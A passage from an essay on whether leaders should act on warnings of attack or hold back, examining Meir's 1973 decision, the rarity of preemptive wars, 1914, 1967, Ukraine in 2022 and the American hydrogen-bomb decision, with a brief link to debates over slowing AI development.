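The cabinet met at noon. Dayan told the ministers to expect war at 6 p.m., and Meir surprised them by saying it might come at four. They were discussing what to do about Syria if only Egypt attacked when the sirens went off at 2 p.m. "So they did surprise us, after all," Meir said. That evening she told the public that Israel had not been surprised. Kissinger had marked his report to Nixon for delivery at 9 a.m. Washington time, an hour after the attack began. In it, he still hoped that "cooler heads will prevail".

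### What did American help depend on?

The archive's historians trace Meir's decision to advice Kissinger had given earlier to two successive Israeli ambassadors, Yitzhak Rabin and Simcha Dinitz. He told them that Israel should never put itself in a position where others could accuse it of starting a war, because it would then struggle to get American aid. The record of an October 7 conversation with Dinitz, which Burr summarizes, gives the advice as "whatever happens, don't be the one that strikes first".

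This was a general warning about consequences rather than a threat to withhold arms. Kissinger's report to Nixon contains no such threat, and neither do the archive's summaries of his calls to Shalev. He may have been blunter in private. Quandt (2023), who ran the Middle East office of the National Security Council during the war, notes that Kissinger's exchanges with Meir through the Israeli ambassadors often left no record in American files. Burr remarks that Kissinger never acknowledged advising against a first strike.

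Meir had also been foreign minister when Israel invaded Sinai in 1956, and she led the diplomatic struggle that followed, which ended in a reluctant Israeli withdrawal. The Israeli historian Hagai Tsoref argues in *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that this taught her the danger of starting a war without American consent. Her predecessor, Levi Eshkol, had waited for Washington's hesitant agreement before attacking in 1967. Her ministers thought the world had tolerated that attack because Israel was small and its neighbors were openly threatening it. In 1973 Israel held wide buffer zones, so the same argument would be much harder to believe.

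American reactions after the fighting began suggest that she was right to worry. "If the Israelis didn't start it," said James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, "it's the first time in 20 years." He wondered aloud whether Israel's account was a cover story. Nixon told Kissinger, "Don't take sides. Nobody ever knows who starts the wars out there." In the same call, Kissinger said that the Arabs had almost certainly started it, partly because of Israel's assurance that morning (State Department, *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and Secretary of State Kissinger*).

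Elazar's prediction that Israel would be blamed in public also came true. Egypt told the United Nations that Israeli aircraft and ships had attacked its forces at 6:30 that morning. But because Israel had waited, Kissinger, who was running American policy while Nixon was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal, did not believe the accusation.

The first benefit of restraint was diplomatic and came within hours. Israel wanted no ceasefire until it had driven the attackers back, and its foreign minister, Abba Eban, asked Kissinger to delay action in the UN Security Council. Kissinger tacitly agreed, and that evening he told a Chinese envoy that he would support a ceasefire only on the prewar lines. This position would have been hard to defend if Israel had fired first, because the Council would have been under pressure to stop an Israeli offensive. Meir's restraint probably did more to secure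 this support than to secure the weapons.

### The airlift

On October 7 Dinitz told Kissinger that his advice was part of the reason Israel had not struck first, and that the United States therefore had a moral obligation to help. Kissinger praised the decision but said that supplying planes would be very difficult.

American officials expected Israel to win quickly. Schlesinger considered the requests excessive and warned that sending arms would anger the Arab states and damage America's image as an honest broker. Kissinger allowed small deliveries, as long as Israel's airline, El Al, picked them up in planes with their markings painted over. On October 9 Dinitz reported that Israel had lost 49 aircraft and about 500 tanks. Nixon then agreed to replace all the losses, but Kissinger still did not want American military planes flying to Israel, and commercial airlines refused to send theirs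 into a war zone. The US Air Force began its airlift on October 13, a week after the attack.

By October 15, according to Tsoref, 18 Phantom fighter-bombers had reached Israel, 14 transport planes had landed and 18 more were on the way. Three days earlier, Schlesinger had described to Kissinger a package that included 30 Skyhawk attack aircraft, 16 Phantoms and 125 tanks. Israel did not get everything it asked for, but Tsoref judges that the supplies made a great difference to the army.

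Kissinger said the main reason for the American airlift was that diplomacy could not produce a ceasefire, so the war would end only when the Arabs saw that they could not win it, according to the Israel State Archives' *Saturday, 13 October*. The Soviet Union was also flying arms to Egypt and Syria, with over 100 flights carrying 2,100 tons on October 13 alone, and the American embassy in Tel Aviv had confirmed that Israel was running short. Washington's stated reasons do not support treating the airlift as proof that Meir's restraint worked.

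All of these reasons could have applied if Israel had struck first. On October 9 Nixon said that "the Israelis must not be allowed to lose", and he did not make this depend on who had started the war. But the first American flight came four days after his promise, even though Israel was the country under attack. Schlesinger and his deputy, William Clements, would have had a better argument for delay if Israel had been the attacker. A first strike might well have delayed or reduced the airlift, but it is hard to believe that it would have prevented it.

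The airlift's timing also limits its value as evidence. Israeli forces had driven the Syrians almost completely back to the old ceasefire line by October 10, before any American military transport had left. They defeated the main Egyptian tank offensive on October 14, a day after the first planes took off. Tsoref cites another historian, David Tal, who thinks Israel was not short of weapons in the first days and asked for arms in case the war went on. The Pentagon's history similarly finds that Dinitz exaggerated the ammunition shortage, although Israel did need more combat aircraft. On October 12 Elazar told ministers that the air force would soon have too few planes to both support the army and defend the country, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word*.

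The American promise of supplies probably mattered before the supplies did, because an army that expects new stocks can use its old ones faster. On October 9 Kissinger urged Israel to hit the Arabs hard without worrying about how much ammunition it used, since the United States would replace it. If Meir had doubted that American help was coming, her generals might have had to fight more cautiously that week.

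### What could a strike have achieved?

In December 1972, Elazar had already said that if a joint attack was coming, Israel should first "act against Syria" and put it out of action for several years, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. On the morning of October 6, he proposed destroying the Syrian air force at noon and then the antiaircraft missiles. If the Syrians attacked at 5 p.m., Israeli planes would then be free to bomb their army.

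Ynetnews quotes him as saying that the missiles would take "another 30 hours". Either that number or his conclusion must be wrong, because 30 hours from noon on Saturday is Sunday evening. Three hours would fit the rest of what he said.

Even three hours would have been too long, because the Arab armies attacked at 2 p.m., which would have left the air force two hours instead of five. It could have bombed Syrian airfields in that time, but most of the missiles would probably still have been working when the Syrian tanks advanced. Cloud over the Golan would have slowed the bombing further by hiding the mobile launchers from pilots.

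The best evidence of how a first strike might have gone comes from the next day, when the Israeli air force attacked Egyptian airfields and the troops crossing the canal. According to the Pentagon's history, it suffered catastrophic losses and did little damage. The Egyptians had learned from 1967, when Israel destroyed most of their air force on the ground, and kept their planes in concrete shelters. Their newest Soviet missile, the SA-6, could shoot down both of Israel's main strike aircraft, and even the United States had no effective countermeasure. Syria had also deployed the missile in large numbers.

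This comparison is somewhat unfair to Elazar. The Israeli pilots on October 7 were attacking an enemy that was already at war and expecting them, while he wanted to hit a different country, Syria, before it opened fire. Surprise could have helped considerably at the Syrian airfields, though less against missile crews who were hours from starting a war.

A strike on Syria would not have stopped the Egyptians from crossing the canal. Marwan reported that Sadat would go ahead whatever the Syrians did. But the Golan was more urgent for Israel because it is much closer to Israeli towns. On October 7 Syrian tanks came close to the bridges over the Jordan River with few Israeli troops in front of them, so even a partly successful air strike could have saved lives and ground there.

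Nobody can say how Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, would have responded to an Israeli attack at noon. His army was in position and might have advanced two hours early. But a heavy blow to his air force might instead have delayed the advance, since Marwan doubted that the Syrians would attack on time even if Israel did not strike first. The American response is just as uncertain, because it would have depended on how Kissinger and Nixon judged an Israeli attack two hours before they had any proof that Syria was going to attack.

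A strike should also be compared with mobilizing, which Israel did, rather than with doing nothing. As an invented example, suppose that an unprepared Israel would suffer 100 units of losses in the war, that the call-up would prevent 30 of them, and that a strike would prevent another 10. The strike would be worthwhile only if the expected harm from losing American help was less than 10. With two hours available and the missiles intact, a strike may have prevented few additional losses. An earlier call-up would probably have helped more than a strike. On the night of October 7, the immigration minister, Natan Peled, asked his colleagues why they had mobilized so late, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

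### Meir's doubts

Meir thought striking first would have helped a great deal. On October 7 she reminded Kissinger that it could have greatly improved Israel's position, but she was asking him for help at the time and had good reason to put a high value on what she had given up. Her remarks to her own colleagues that day are better evidence. She told them that if Israel ever found itself in this situation again, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start."

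According to Tsoref, that was the only time during the war that she expressed remorse over the decision. Drawing on her office's journal, the archive's historians describe her as "tormented by uncertainty" about it through the first days. Tsoref still sees the decision as part of a consistent policy of keeping American support for the war and the negotiations that would follow. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, puts more weight on what Israel's leaders did before October. He thinks they failed in their political judgment and that the attack did not really surprise them.

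Meir's doubts came as she learned how badly the war was going. On October 6 she and her ministers were nearly certain that an attack was coming but did not think it was very dangerous. She told Keating that Israel would win. That evening Dayan predicted on television that the army would smite the enemy "hip and thigh", and at 1:30 the next morning Allon reported to Washington that the situation was satisfactory. By that afternoon Dayan was warning that the Arabs meant to conquer Israel itself. About 2,200 Israeli soldiers had died by the end of the war, four times as many as in 1967.

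If Meir had known this on the morning of October 6, a strike would have looked more valuable to her. American support would have looked more valuable too, because a longer and bloodier war would use up more planes and tanks than Israel could replace on its own.

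## How often does preparing for an attack provoke one?

In June 1941 Stalin kept his troops out of their positions because he feared starting a war. The decision rule represents this risk as q, the chance that acting provokes an attack that was not otherwise coming. With the invented numbers used earlier, a leader who thinks a warning is as likely to be right as wrong should act if q is below 0.3. The decision therefore depends on whether q is usually nearer to 0.03 or to 0.5.

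Nobody has measured q directly. The nearest substitute is the political scientist Dan Reiter's count of preemptive wars in his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*.

### Three preemptive wars

A preemptive war begins when a state strikes first because it believes it is about to be attacked. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) distinguishes this from a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Provocation mostly works through preemption. The defender mobilizes, and the other side takes this for preparation to attack and strikes first. If preemptive wars are rare, provoked wars should be rare too.

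Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, uses a standard list of 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. Three wars would be about 4 percent of that total.

Other scholars dispute the count in both directions. According to RAND, Stephen Van Evera thinks there were more than three, and that the few there were did enormous damage. Scott Sagan's work on 1914 suggests a lower count, since he thinks the great powers went to war less from fear of a first strike than to keep their commitments to allies. Lindley estimates that 29 percent of his 79 wars were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent. Roughly, he counted a war as preemptive or preventive when a state content with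 the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. He could not use his data to separate attackers who feared an imminent attack from those worried about the distant future, so his highest figure, about 26 wars, is best read as a generous upper limit on the number of preemptive ones.

Korea hardly belongs in an estimate of q, which leaves two wars. The UN army was advancing through North Korea toward the Chinese border, and China feared that it would keep going. Betts, in a 2003 essay also called *Striking First*, thinks it almost certainly would have stopped. Either way, China was alarmed by an advancing army rather than by a neighbor's precautions.

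Reiter explains that preemptive wars are rare because leaders know about the danger and use diplomacy to avoid wars they do not want. Betts argues that governments can rarely be sure whether an enemy is preparing to attack or is just nervous, which makes them reluctant to attack first. States that strike first also risk a reputation for aggression, which held Meir back in 1973. RAND adds that states planning to attack try to hide it, so their victims seldom get the chance to preempt. This secrecy makes preemptive wars rarer, but it does not make mobilizing in plain view any safer.

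The larger problem is that Reiter counted only wars. Estimating q would require a list of crises in which a state visibly prepared for an attack that was not coming, and the share of those in which the other side then attacked. A list of wars omits crises in which one side mobilized and the other did not attack, and crises in which a leader was too worried to mobilize.

Reiter's more recent work does look at crises. In the introduction to *Untied Hands* (2025), he writes that inadvertent escalation to war "almost never happens", especially after 1945, when aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications made it easier for governments to watch the other side and control their own forces. His best-known example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American nuclear bombers were on hair-trigger alert, and Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. Lin-Greenberg (2024) recounts in *Wars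 are not accidents* that American leaders held off on retaliating. Betts thinks this crisis could have ended like 1914 or worse, while Reiter thinks it was much less dangerous than most people believe.

Even if Reiter is right, a provoked war can be deliberate, as in 1967, when Israel's government chose to attack after long deliberation. Two of the three preemptive wars on Reiter's list came after 1945, so better communications did not end them. It is also hard to know when a crisis has safely passed. Lin-Greenberg cites Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 as one that did not ignite a full-scale conflict. Fourteen months later, Israel attacked Iran, and the two countries fought for twelve days.

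### What does the opponent want?

An average over two centuries is of limited use to a leader facing one particular opponent. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that the same defensive step can have opposite effects depending on what the opponent wants, and he described two models of how this happens.

In the spiral model, both sides would be content with peace. One arms because it feels insecure. The other cannot see the motive, takes the weapons as a sign of hostility and arms in turn, which seems to confirm the first side's fears. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) traces the problem to the lack of any authority above states, which makes it hard even for satisfied states to get what they want. If this model applies, mobilizing is dangerous and a leader should reassure the opponent.

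In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand and looks for weakness. According to a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, if the other side makes concessions, the opponent assumes it made them out of fear and issues new demands backed by new threats. When the other side finally stands firm, the opponent may not believe it and may go too far, starting a war that neither side expected. If this model applies, restraint is dangerous and visible preparation may keep the peace.

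The political scientist Paul Poast notes in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* (2021) that Jervis thought both the spiral model and the deterrence model were necessary to explain the two world wars. The usual reading is that 1914 was a spiral and the 1930s were a failure of deterrence. Stalin's restraint would have been reasonable toward a nervous Germany that wanted no war in the east, but it only made Hitler's invasion easier.

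A leader therefore has to judge the opponent's aims before choosing, but from much the same evidence that produced the warning. Troops massed on a border, for example, are consistent with both models. The decision rule keeps the two possibilities separate. In the deterrence model, visible preparation may raise r by making the opponent call off the attack, while q belongs to the spiral model.

Fear alone is not enough to make an opponent attack. He must think that striking first would help him. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, gives a formula for this. If one side has mobilized forces m₁ and the other m₂, the side that attacks first wins with probability

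**λm₁ / (λm₁ + m₂)**

where λ measures the advantage of attacking over defending. Suppose that both sides have mobilized equally. If λ is 1, each has an even chance whoever fires first, and a frightened state loses nothing by waiting to find out what its neighbor intends. If λ is 3, the attacker wins 75 percent of the time. A state that waits, and turns out to have been right to be afraid, sees its own chances fall to 25 percent. Under those conditions even a moderate suspicion can be reason enough to attack.

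The opponent's belief about λ is what counts, and it may be wrong. Before 1914 almost all European armies believed that the attacker had the advantage, although barbed wire and machine guns had already made this false.

Slantchev's main results are for cases where the defender has the advantage. War can still break out in these cases if the defender has mobilized enough to be willing to fight but too little to make the challenger give up. Both sides know what they are facing by then, so the war does not result from a mistake by either of them. This suggests that a halfhearted mobilization can be riskier than a thorough one. Slantchev quotes the Russian statesman Sergei Witte, who wrote that "preparation for war does not make war inevitable", and thinks his model largely supports that claim.

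### Anger and honor

An opponent may also attack because he is angry. In *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, Cho (2018) criticizes scholars for lacking a proper theory of provocation and for attributing its dangers to accidents or misread signals. He defines a provocative effect as an increase in a state's resolve to escalate, caused by its adversary's escalation. In his theory, anger and concern for honor produce this increase.

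Cho tested the idea with a survey experiment on members of the public. He measured anger, concern for honor and resolve in a provocation group and a control group, and examined how far anger and concern for honor accounted for differences in resolve. He then used the findings to build three game-theoretic models, one of naval blockades and tripwire forces, one of deliberate provocations meant to show resolve, and one of border skirmishes that grow into wars.

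Cho used Chinese sources for his two main historical cases, China's 1962 war with India and its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. The Indian case is closer to the question of defensive preparation. From late 1961 India set up military posts in territory that China also claimed, and in October 1962 China attacked. The fighting with the Soviet Union led to a Soviet nuclear threat and then to talks. Cho also reviews three shorter crises: the 2001 collision of an American surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter, North Korea's 2010 shelling of Yeonpyeong Island, and the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal. He concludes that provocation can significantly affect real crises.

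Only the Indian case became a full-scale war, but one in five is not an estimate of q, because Cho chose these crises for what they could show about provocation. A survey of the public is also only indirect evidence about the few people who decide on war, though an angry public can push them. More importantly, by provocation he means things like harsh rhetoric and low-level violence. Dispersing one's own aircraft or calling up one's own reservists is much less likely to anger people than an insult or a dead soldier, unless the government does it with threats and parades. During the Cuban crisis, Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, preferred a naval blockade to an air strike partly because a sudden military move might provoke the Soviets into a response. Both options were actions against the Soviets, and even the blockade went well beyond preparing to defend the United States.

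### July 1914

On June 28, 1914, an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. A month later Austria-Hungary, with German encouragement, declared war on Serbia. Russia backed Serbia and ordered general mobilization on July 30. Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilizing, and declared war on Russia on August 1 when it did not.

German planners believed they could beat France or Russia but would struggle against both at once. They intended to knock out France before the slower Russian army was ready, then move their own east. Each day of Russian mobilization left less time for this plan, so the generals pressed to begin at once. The other great powers had also built their war plans around rapid mobilization and attack. In Betts's account, once any of them began mobilizing, the rest had to follow or risk being caught unready.

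Russia's mobilization clearly sped up the war, but it is much less clear that it caused the war. Austria-Hungary was already fighting Serbia, and Russia could not have stayed out without abandoning its ally. German leaders also thought that war with Russia was inevitable and that their chances would worsen as Russia built railways and modernized its army. RAND uses 1914 as an example of both preemptive and preventive pressure. But Richard Ned Lebow finds that Germany had passed up better opportunities to attack Russia earlier, which suggests that its leaders were not bound to attack in 1914. If provocation means causing an attack that would not otherwise have come, 1914 is perhaps only a partial example. Even so, it has done more than any other crisis to make leaders afraid of mobilizing, possibly including Stalin.

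### Egypt in 1967

Egypt's experience in 1967 fits the definition better. In mid-May Soviet officials falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, moved his army into Sinai, told the UN peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on June 5. Egypt's response to the false warning helped bring on an attack that Israel does not seem to have decided on before Egypt acted.

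Nasser had made it very hard for Israel to wait. Betts explains that Israel, inside its 1967 borders, was small enough for an Arab offensive to cut it to pieces. It could match the Arab armies only by calling up all its reserves, and it could not keep so many workers in uniform for long without risking economic collapse. Betts considers the 1967 war the one clearly justified preemptive war, and calls the evidence that the Arabs were preparing to attack "as good as such evidence ever gets".

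Nasser, however, had decided not to strike first. He expected an Israeli attack and told his commanders that Egypt would have to absorb it, because he thought the side that fired first would lose international support and that an Egyptian attack might bring in the United States. Meir reasoned similarly six years later, but she had soldiers in fortified positions and an air force on alert. Nasser had made his army look threatening enough to invite an attack without protecting it against one. His planes were sitting in the open, and Israel destroyed most of them within hours.

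This is still not a pure example of preparation provoking an attack. Israel had said for ten years that it would treat closing the strait as an act of war, and Nasser's speeches in those weeks were alarming. Israel would have had a much weaker reason to attack if Egypt had dug in along the canal but left the strait open and the UN force in place. Most of the provocation probably came from steps Egypt did not need for its defense.

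### Ukraine in 2022

American officials began warning Ukraine in the fall of 2021 that Russia might invade, and the warnings grew more specific through the winter. President Volodymyr Zelensky played them down in public. At a press conference in late January 2022, he complained that talk of imminent war was spreading panic and damaging the economy. On February 22 he announced a limited call-up of reservists and said general mobilization was not yet necessary. He ordered general mobilization on February 24, after the invasion had begun.

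Zelensky explained his reasons more fully in a Washington Post interview that August. He said that telling Ukrainians to prepare for war would have cost the country $7 billion a month from October on. He also thought many people would have left and the Russians would then have taken the country in days. These losses belong to C in the decision rule and have little to do with provoking Russia.

Later accounts report that the Ukrainian armed forces did make some preparations out of public view, and moved many of their aircraft and air defense launchers shortly before the first missiles landed, which helps explain why so many survived. They also report that many Ukrainian officials doubted until very late that Russia would try to take Kyiv, and expected any attack to fall mainly on the east. Zelensky's public calm therefore came partly from a calculation about the economy and partly from disbelief,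 like that of the French and German governments.

Since the warning was true, Ukraine provides no direct evidence about q. It does show how little restraint achieves against an attacker who has already decided to invade. Moscow accused Ukraine of preparing an offensive in the Donbas region anyway, just as Hitler had pointed to a Soviet buildup. Russian forces overran much of southern Ukraine in the first week, and an earlier call-up might have slowed them there.

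### How large is q?

Lindley describes a database of about 2,300 militarized disputes since 1816, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Three preemptive wars among 2,300 disputes is about one in 770. That rate is far too low for q, because most of these disputes were minor and did not involve anything like mobilization. Nobody has counted the ones that did, so the table uses three guesses at their number. It compares Reiter's three wars with the 26 that Lindley's highest estimate would allow.

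| Share of disputes with serious preparation for war | Number of disputes | Rate using Reiter's 3 wars | Rate using Lindley's highest figure, 26 wars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 230 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 in 20 | 115 | 3% | 23% |
| 1 in 50 | 46 | 7% | 57% |

The last column is much too pessimistic because it counts every preventive war as provoked by a defender's mobilization. Reiter's column may be somewhat too optimistic if Van Evera is right that Reiter missed some cases. For an ordinary crisis, a q of less than 10 percent seems a fair guess. In the earlier example, a q that low makes acting worthwhile once the warning has a 30 percent chance of being true.

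The crises of 1914 and 1967 were unusual because the attacker believed that striking first would bring a great advantage and could not safely wait. Germany's plan depended on staying ahead of Russia's mobilization timetable, and Israel's economy could not support a long mobilization. A leader who sees both conditions in an opponent should assume a q well above the average. If neither is present, history gives little support for a fear of provocation strong enough to outweigh a serious warning.

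All of these rates have a selection problem, because leaders are more likely to mobilize when they think it is safe and to hold back when they think it might start a war. Gleditsch, in a review of Reiter's book, notes that leaders tend to be careful and to recognize and avoid risky tactics. If so, wars of this kind are rare partly because leaders fear them, and the dangerous mobilizations are missing from the record because nobody ordered them. The true q for a hesitating leader could then be higher than the rate among leaders who mobilized.

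Deterrence also distorts the figures. When a state mobilizes and no attack follows, an observer usually cannot tell whether the warning was false or the enemy changed his mind. Any cases in which the enemy had been about to attack do not belong in an estimate of q. Counting them as false warnings makes q look smaller than it is and hides part of the benefit of mobilizing, which prevented a war in those cases. The opposite error is to blame a mobilization for an attack that was coming anyway, as people may have done with 1914.

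Leaders' caution would bias the figures less if their fears were usually well founded, but Stalin's were not. He held back when there was almost nothing an alert could have provoked, so his case does not appear in any count of mobilizations. Without knowing how many other leaders have done the same, one cannot say whether the missing cases were mostly dangerous or mostly harmless.

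## Was fear of a rival's gain justified in earlier weapons races?

Stalin and Meir worried about how other countries would react to what they did. Neither worried that a competitor would pull ahead while they held back, which is what opponents of an AI slowdown now fear from China. The Cold War offers better tests of that fear. Four times between 1949 and 1972, American leaders had to judge what the Soviet Union would do with a weapon if the United States held back. In 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast several times more Soviet long-range missiles than the Soviets built. But in the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded a germ weapons program it had promised by treaty to give up.

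### The hydrogen bomb

On September 23, 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The news surprised most officials, but Herbert York, a physicist who later ran one of the two American weapons laboratories, argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that it should not have. He points out that most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that a Soviet bomb would take four or five years, and the Soviets took four years and six weeks.

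Some physicists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite a fusion reaction in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked for an effort as large as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The commission referred the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

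The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on October 29 and 30, and none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they were alarmed that its power would have no upper limit, since its makers could always add more deuterium. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

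The same men recommended that the United States look into producing more bomb material and develop more atomic weapons for the battlefield. They opposed the Super partly on security grounds. The majority wrote that if the Soviets used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" in reply. The United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs by then, and the first Soviet test had taken place two months earlier.

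The majority also hoped that American restraint would set an example, and they wrongly doubted that the Soviets would have a Super within ten years. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect the Soviets to follow the example. But the argument about retaliation did not depend on Soviet restraint, because it was meant for the case in which the Soviets went ahead.

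The commissioners split three to two against the Super. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), setting out points on which all five agreed. They thought that the Soviets could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans could, that the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test, and that by 1956 Supers might not add much to the area of Soviet territory that American bombs could destroy. Gordon Dean, who sided with Strauss, objected that publicly renouncing the weapon would give the Soviets a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence.

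Truman asked the secretaries of state and defense and Lilienthal to advise him, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had largely persuaded him by January 19, 1950. They argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon, and that an American decision not to build it would not stop anyone else. Truman's meeting with the three advisers on January 31 lasted seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The story comes from an assistant to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterward.

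That day, Truman publicly said that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman's question was a good one, but it addressed only r in the decision rule. If the Soviets could and would build the bomb, American restraint would avert little of the danger the scientists had warned about, and r would be close to zero. Truman also needed to know C, which is how much the United States would lose by going without the bomb. The committee had told him that C was small, but he did not take this up.

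### What the Soviets were doing

The Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb when Truman decided that he had to race them. In the spring of 1948, almost two years earlier, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them, had passed on details of American research on the bomb. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took his report as proof of an intensive American effort and set up a second theoretical team, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. But the Americans had hardly started in 1948. York writes that their project had never had high priority and had produced no practical result.

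*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) gives the dates and yields of three of the four most important tests. York describes the fourth, Bravo.

| Date | Country | Yield | Device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Over 10 megatons | "Mike", a two-stage device weighing about 80 tons, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 megatons | "Layer cake", a bomb that aircraft could carry, with about 80 percent of its energy from fission |
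| March 1, 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | "Bravo", a two-stage device that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft |
| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | A two-stage bomb that aircraft could carry |

A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 0.015 megatons. In a two-stage device, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel, which allows very large yields. The American lead was nine months if the Soviet "layer cake" counts as a hydrogen bomb, or three years if only two-stage devices count.

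### What would waiting have cost?

Strauss believed that if the United States had started work on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", only after a successful Soviet test, it would not have had time to catch up. York tested this by working out what would probably have happened if the United States had given up the Super in 1950 but kept improving its atomic bombs, and the Soviets had ignored the gesture.

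In both of York's scenarios, the Soviets test the layer cake in August 1953, as they really did. By then the United States has a half-megaton fission bomb, which it actually tested in November 1952, so the Soviets have caught up but not passed it. The Soviet test sets off an American crash program with better computers and more political support than in 1950. York estimates that the program produces a two-stage device between September 1955 and April 1956.

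York thinks the Soviets would most likely have taken until 1957 or 1958 to develop a superbomb, because without the American Mike test they would not have known that a much better design existed. In the worst plausible case, they would still have succeeded in November 1955, and the United States would have been at most about five months behind. York concludes that five months would not have mattered, because a country needs years to turn a prototype into a large force.

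The worst case now looks more likely than York thought. Using Russian sources that he did not have, Wellerstein and Geist argue that the layer cake probably helped the Soviets find the two-stage design. An early Soviet sketch shows a layer cake and an atomic bomb inside the same heavy box, which suggests that the Soviets could have reached the two-stage design on their own. But even the worst case was only a delay that the United States could have withstood.

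Bundy accepts York's technical case and calls Strauss's fear "almost surely nonsense". But he thinks no president could have survived politically after renouncing the bomb if the Soviets had then tested one. This political risk to Truman was real, though it was different from the military defeat Strauss had predicted.

York also argues that restraint might have worked. It could have put off the Super until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. He puts the chance at much less than even but thinks the prize was worth a small risk. Call the chance that the rival also holds back s, the benefit if neither side builds the weapon B, and the loss if only the rival builds it D. Holding back is then worthwhile when

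**s·B > (1 − s)·D**

If s is 0.1, B has to be more than nine times D. Truman and the Joint Chiefs thought that s was about zero and D was enormous. York's history suggests that D was small but provides much less evidence about s. The evidence on s is discouraging, since Bundy found no sign that Stalin and his scientists ever hesitated over whether to build the bomb.

### The test ban that nobody proposed to Stalin

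The United States could also have offered to hold back only if the Soviets did. Fermi and Rabi suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the Super. They argued that the pledge would not require inspectors because other countries could probably detect any test from outside, as the United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test. Nobody could be sure of having a working Super without testing it. Bundy concludes that the two governments could have agreed simply not to test, and he regrets that no one presented such a choice to Truman.

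This is a little too strong. Truman learned from the commission's memorandum that two of the scientists favored renouncing the Super only if the Soviets made the same pledge. Even Strauss and Dean wanted him to approach Moscow secretly before going ahead. But nobody gave him a plan that combined the pledge with a means of checking it. The scientists kept their advice secret, as they had agreed to, while the Super's supporters lobbied hard. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military science during the war, tried privately in early 1952 to get the first test postponed, but Acheson would not reopen the question.

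Verification would probably have worked for large tests. Within about a month of the Soviet test in August 1953, a panel that included Fermi had studied the fallout and established that the bomb involved a substantial fusion reaction. The panel could also estimate how much uranium it contained. Drafting the agreement would have been harder, because both countries wanted to use small fusion reactions to improve their atomic bombs, and experts still disagree about whether the 1953 Soviet bomb was a true hydrogen bomb.

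Stalin was the larger obstacle, and he would probably have refused a ban on fusion tests. Reviewing David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in 1995, The New York Review of Books reported that Stalin saw the American plan for international control of atomic energy as a way to keep an American monopoly. He would have had similar grounds to suspect a test ban, because it would have left the United States far ahead in atomic bombs.

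But the United States would have lost very little by asking Stalin. American scientists had no workable design until the spring of 1951, when they also ran their first fusion experiments. Truman could have offered a test ban in February 1950, let the theoretical work continue and negotiated for a year without postponing any tests. With a conditional offer, D is only what the United States loses by waiting for an answer. If Stalin had accepted and then cheated, fallout from the first illegal test would have revealed it, and York's worst case is a fair estimate of the damage.

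### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. It launched the first two satellites that autumn. According to a CIA history (1975), American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile program had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", a period in which the Soviets would have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground.

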